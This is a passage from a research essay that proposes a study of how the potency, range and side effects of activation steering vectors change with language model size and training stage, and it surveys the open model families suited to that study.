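A positive result means that the large model needs less strength. Both strengths must be shares of activation length. Range needs its own measurement.

Pinto fits a curve only if there are at least five strengths, the highest is at least four times the lowest, and the half-effect point lies between them. Only one of 25 pairs of curves from his earlier work met this rule. He also had to exclude a case in which the model's text broke down at high strength and the response reversed. In that case, the fitted curve gave a shift of +20.4, while the point where the measured response first crossed one-half gave a shift of −3.6. The curve should therefore include only strengths at which the text is still coherent.

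### Averages that hide reversals

An average effect of +1 could mean that steering moved every answer by +1, or that it moved three-quarters of the answers by +2 and the rest by −2. A model with the second pattern would be much less controllable. Braun therefore reports the fraction of examples that move the wrong way, and a study of scale should report this fraction for each model.

In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found vectors that reliably separate texts with a concept from texts without it but suppress the concept when added. They found these vectors in the outputs of attention heads, the separate units within each layer's attention mechanism, in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and developed a way to identify them without generating text. Reversing the vectors' sign improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments,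 by between 0.9 and 138 percent.

A vector that detects a state well may steer the model away from that state. A researcher who expects it to steer toward the state could mistake it for a weak vector. It is safer to choose the vector's sign on one set of prompts and measure its effect on another.

### What predicts steerability before any steering?

Some properties of the activations predict how well a vector will work. One is the separation between examples with and without the behavior, which Braun measured along the vector for 36 behaviors in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model:

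d′ = |mean with − mean without| ÷ √(average of the two variances)

One useful measure is d′. Unlike a probe's accuracy, it has no maximum, so it can keep rising after accuracy reaches 100 percent. Another is how closely the activation differences for individual examples point in the direction of their average. Behaviors with higher values on either measure had larger steering effects and fewer reversals. Both measures require little enough compute to calculate for every checkpoint.

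Braun also checked how many examples it takes to get a stable vector. For most behaviors, a vector computed from 150 pairs of examples had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to one computed from 500 pairs. Larger models may need more, so a study should repeat this check at every size.

*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measured the lowest steering strength at which each refusal-related sparse autoencoder latent raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Latents whose directions lie close to those of many others needed less strength, possibly because steering with one also activates neighbors that promote refusal.

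At layer 20, the correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.29 in Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and −0.55 with 9 billion. This difference may partly reflect depth, because layer 20 is at a different relative depth in each model, and the correlation at layer 22 of the smaller model was −0.51. Khan and colleagues suggest that larger models have more structured latents.

The choice of layer also reverses which model looks easier to steer:

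| Latents that never reached the target | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| At layer 20 | 12% | 3% |
| About 85% of the way through | 27% | 46% |

A fair comparison needs to test each model at several relative depths. It also needs to include the latents that never reached the target, recorded as needing more than the highest strength tested. Excluding them would bias the comparison in favor of the model with the most failures.

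### A study that could decide

The study needs a family of models in at least five sizes, preferably seven, doubling from 1 billion to 64 billion parameters. All the models should be trained on the same text in the same order, without distillation, which complicates the Gemma 2 results. Training three models at each size, with different random seeds, would show how much models of the same size differ by chance.

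Extra runs at each model size make smaller changes detectable. Suppose steering scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 5 points. With one run at each of seven sizes, the fitted change from the smallest model to the largest has to reach about 15 points to be statistically significant, while with three runs at each size, 7 points is enough.

Each training run should save checkpoints after the same amounts of text. If every model trained on 20 tokens per parameter and the study used only the finished models, the amount of training text would rise in proportion to model size, and no analysis could separate their effects.

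Every base model should then train on the same fine-tuning examples, preference pairs and reinforcement learning tasks, with a copy saved after each stage. The match can't be perfect, because models train on their own answers in reinforcement learning, and models of different sizes will give different answers to the same tasks.

About a hundred concepts would be enough, for example 40 character traits, 30 emotions and 30 neutral concepts such as dust or Europe. If the effect of steering changes with model size for sycophancy but not for dust, post-training is the more likely cause, because it doesn't target concepts like dust. Researchers should use the same texts to extract the vectors from every model.

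The researchers would test ten strengths in each direction, from 1 to 100 percent of activation length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* uses the length of the current token's activation instead of an average, which keeps the percentage constant even when lengths vary within an answer. With 20 prompts per strength, each model would give 40,000 answers before any controls. The researchers would then compare the models again at the strengths that lower coherence by the same amount, such as 5 points out of 100. *Rule vs.Consequence* suggests another way to check whether an edit is too extreme, which is to measure how many of the activation's dimensions stay within three standard deviations of their usual average. At the paper's highest strength in Qwen, 94.2 percent did.

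| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Decodability | d′ on texts not used to find the vector |
| Potency | strength needed for half of the full effect, after subtracting the effect of equally long vectors |
| Range | largest effect that costs no more than 5 points of coherence |
| Stability | movement along the vector when researchers reword the prompt, and over a 20-turn conversation |
| Side effects | average change in other behaviors when the intended change is equal in all models |

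### What the three hypotheses predict

The researchers would fit the following regression to each outcome y:

y = a + b × log₂(parameters) + c × log₂(training tokens) + s(stage) + concept + run + error

The coefficient b is the change in the outcome when the parameter count doubles while training text and stage stay the same, and c is the change when the amount of pretraining text doubles while parameter count and stage stay the same. The term s has a separate value for fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, each compared with the base model. The concept and run terms account for differences between concepts and between training runs, so that a hundred concepts measured in one model don't count as a hundred models.

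For potency, y can be the negative log₂ of the half-effect strength. If that strength rises from 20 percent of activation length in the 1-billion-parameter model to 40 percent in the 64-billion-parameter model, y falls by 1 over six doublings in size, so b is about −0.17.

| Term | If larger models represent concepts more cleanly | If later layers dilute or correct the edit | If training matters more than size |
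|---|---|---|---|
| b for decodability | positive | zero or positive | near zero |
| b for potency | positive | negative | near zero |
| b for range | positive | near zero for dilution, negative for correction | near zero |
| b for stability | no clear prediction | positive for correction | near zero |
| b for side effects | negative | no clear prediction | near zero |
| c and s | small | small | large |

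"Near zero" should be defined in advance, such as a change of less than 5 points from the smallest model to the largest, which is 6b. The results would support the training hypothesis only if the entire confidence interval for 6b lay within that limit. The effect of preference training should also be larger than 6b.

Several of the explanations could be true together. Larger models might represent concepts more cleanly and also correct edits more, and these effects could offset each other, leaving b for potency close to zero even though size matters. Adding d′ to the potency regression would help separate them. If cleaner representation makes larger models easier to steer, b should shrink. If correction is offsetting that benefit, b should become negative.

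A test by Shih and colleagues could show when later layers have used an edit. They added a vector at one layer and subtracted it again at a later one. When they subtracted it early, the task-specific effect disappeared, so the model still depended on the vector itself at that point. Repeating the test at the same relative depths in models of different sizes would show whether larger models need more layers to act on the vector. Measuring how much of the vector remains at each layer would also help test whether later layers correct the edit.

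The slope b may also differ between training stages. Fitting a separate slope for each stage would test whether the same post-training changes a large model more than a small one.

### Which open models come closest?

| Family | Sizes | Useful features | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | up to 12B | same text in the same order, many checkpoints, repeated runs of small models | no matched post-training |
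| Olmicro | 275M, 450M, 810M, 1.4B, 2.7B | one recipe, 1,707 checkpoints | base models only, all small |
| OLMo-2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | base, fine-tuned, preference-trained and final versions | only four sizes, released at different times |
| Apertus 1.5 | 8B, 70B | base, fine-tuned and reinforcement-learned versions | only two sizes |

Olmicro, released by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) on November 30, 2026, is the closest recent match for the pretraining part. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) describes it as a suite in the tradition of Pythia, with a consistent recipe across five sizes. However, according to *Ai2 の Olmicro* (oaoage, 2026), four of every five layers are recurrent, so they carry a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. A steering result in Olmicro therefore might not hold in standard transformers.

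OLMo-2 is better for studying post-training. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists matched versions at all four sizes, and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses closely spaced pretraining checkpoints for the three smaller ones. Adding the 1- and 13-billion-parameter models to Deshpande and colleagues' comparison would be a first step that needs little compute, although a correlation across four sizes would have to reach 0.95 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes models of up to 70 billion parameters but lists a preference-trained checkpoint only for the smaller model.

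Ai2 has published the data and code for post-training Olmo 3, so an outside team could put all five Olmicro sizes, or several Pythia sizes, through the same post-training stages without having to pretrain the models. That would test the regression at small sizes. A steering study could also combine model families in a grid of family and size, as *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) does for mathematical reasoning. It could then estimate the effect of size within each family, though the sizes in a family may still differ in their training.

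To measure how much the training data matter at a fixed model size, researchers could follow *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026). It compares ten Pythia models that differ only in random seed, then 25 models with 1 billion parameters trained on different mixtures of text. Repeating these comparisons with steering vectors would show whether changing the data has more effect than changing the seed.

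### What only frontier laboratories could measure

Outside researchers can edit the activations of very large open models such as DeepSeek-V3.1, but they lack smaller versions trained in the same way. Only frontier developers can test whether a trend found between 1 and 64 billion parameters continues in their largest models, or track a steering vector through a full-scale reinforcement learning run.

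Extrapolating from small models is a poor substitute for measuring large ones. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) repeatedly estimated how prediction error falls with model size, basing each estimate on 128 training runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The estimates agreed well near the tested sizes but differed widely when extended to much larger models. Steering measurements would face the same problem, and a change in post-training could break the trend altogether.

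Developers could contribute without revealing how large their models are, because the slope b depends only on the ratios between sizes. A developer could report that one model has eight times as many parameters as another, and give each model's half-effect strength, range and coherence loss for a public list of concepts. Results from a few checkpoints of one reinforcement learning run would add an estimate of s at a scale that no open model family reaches.
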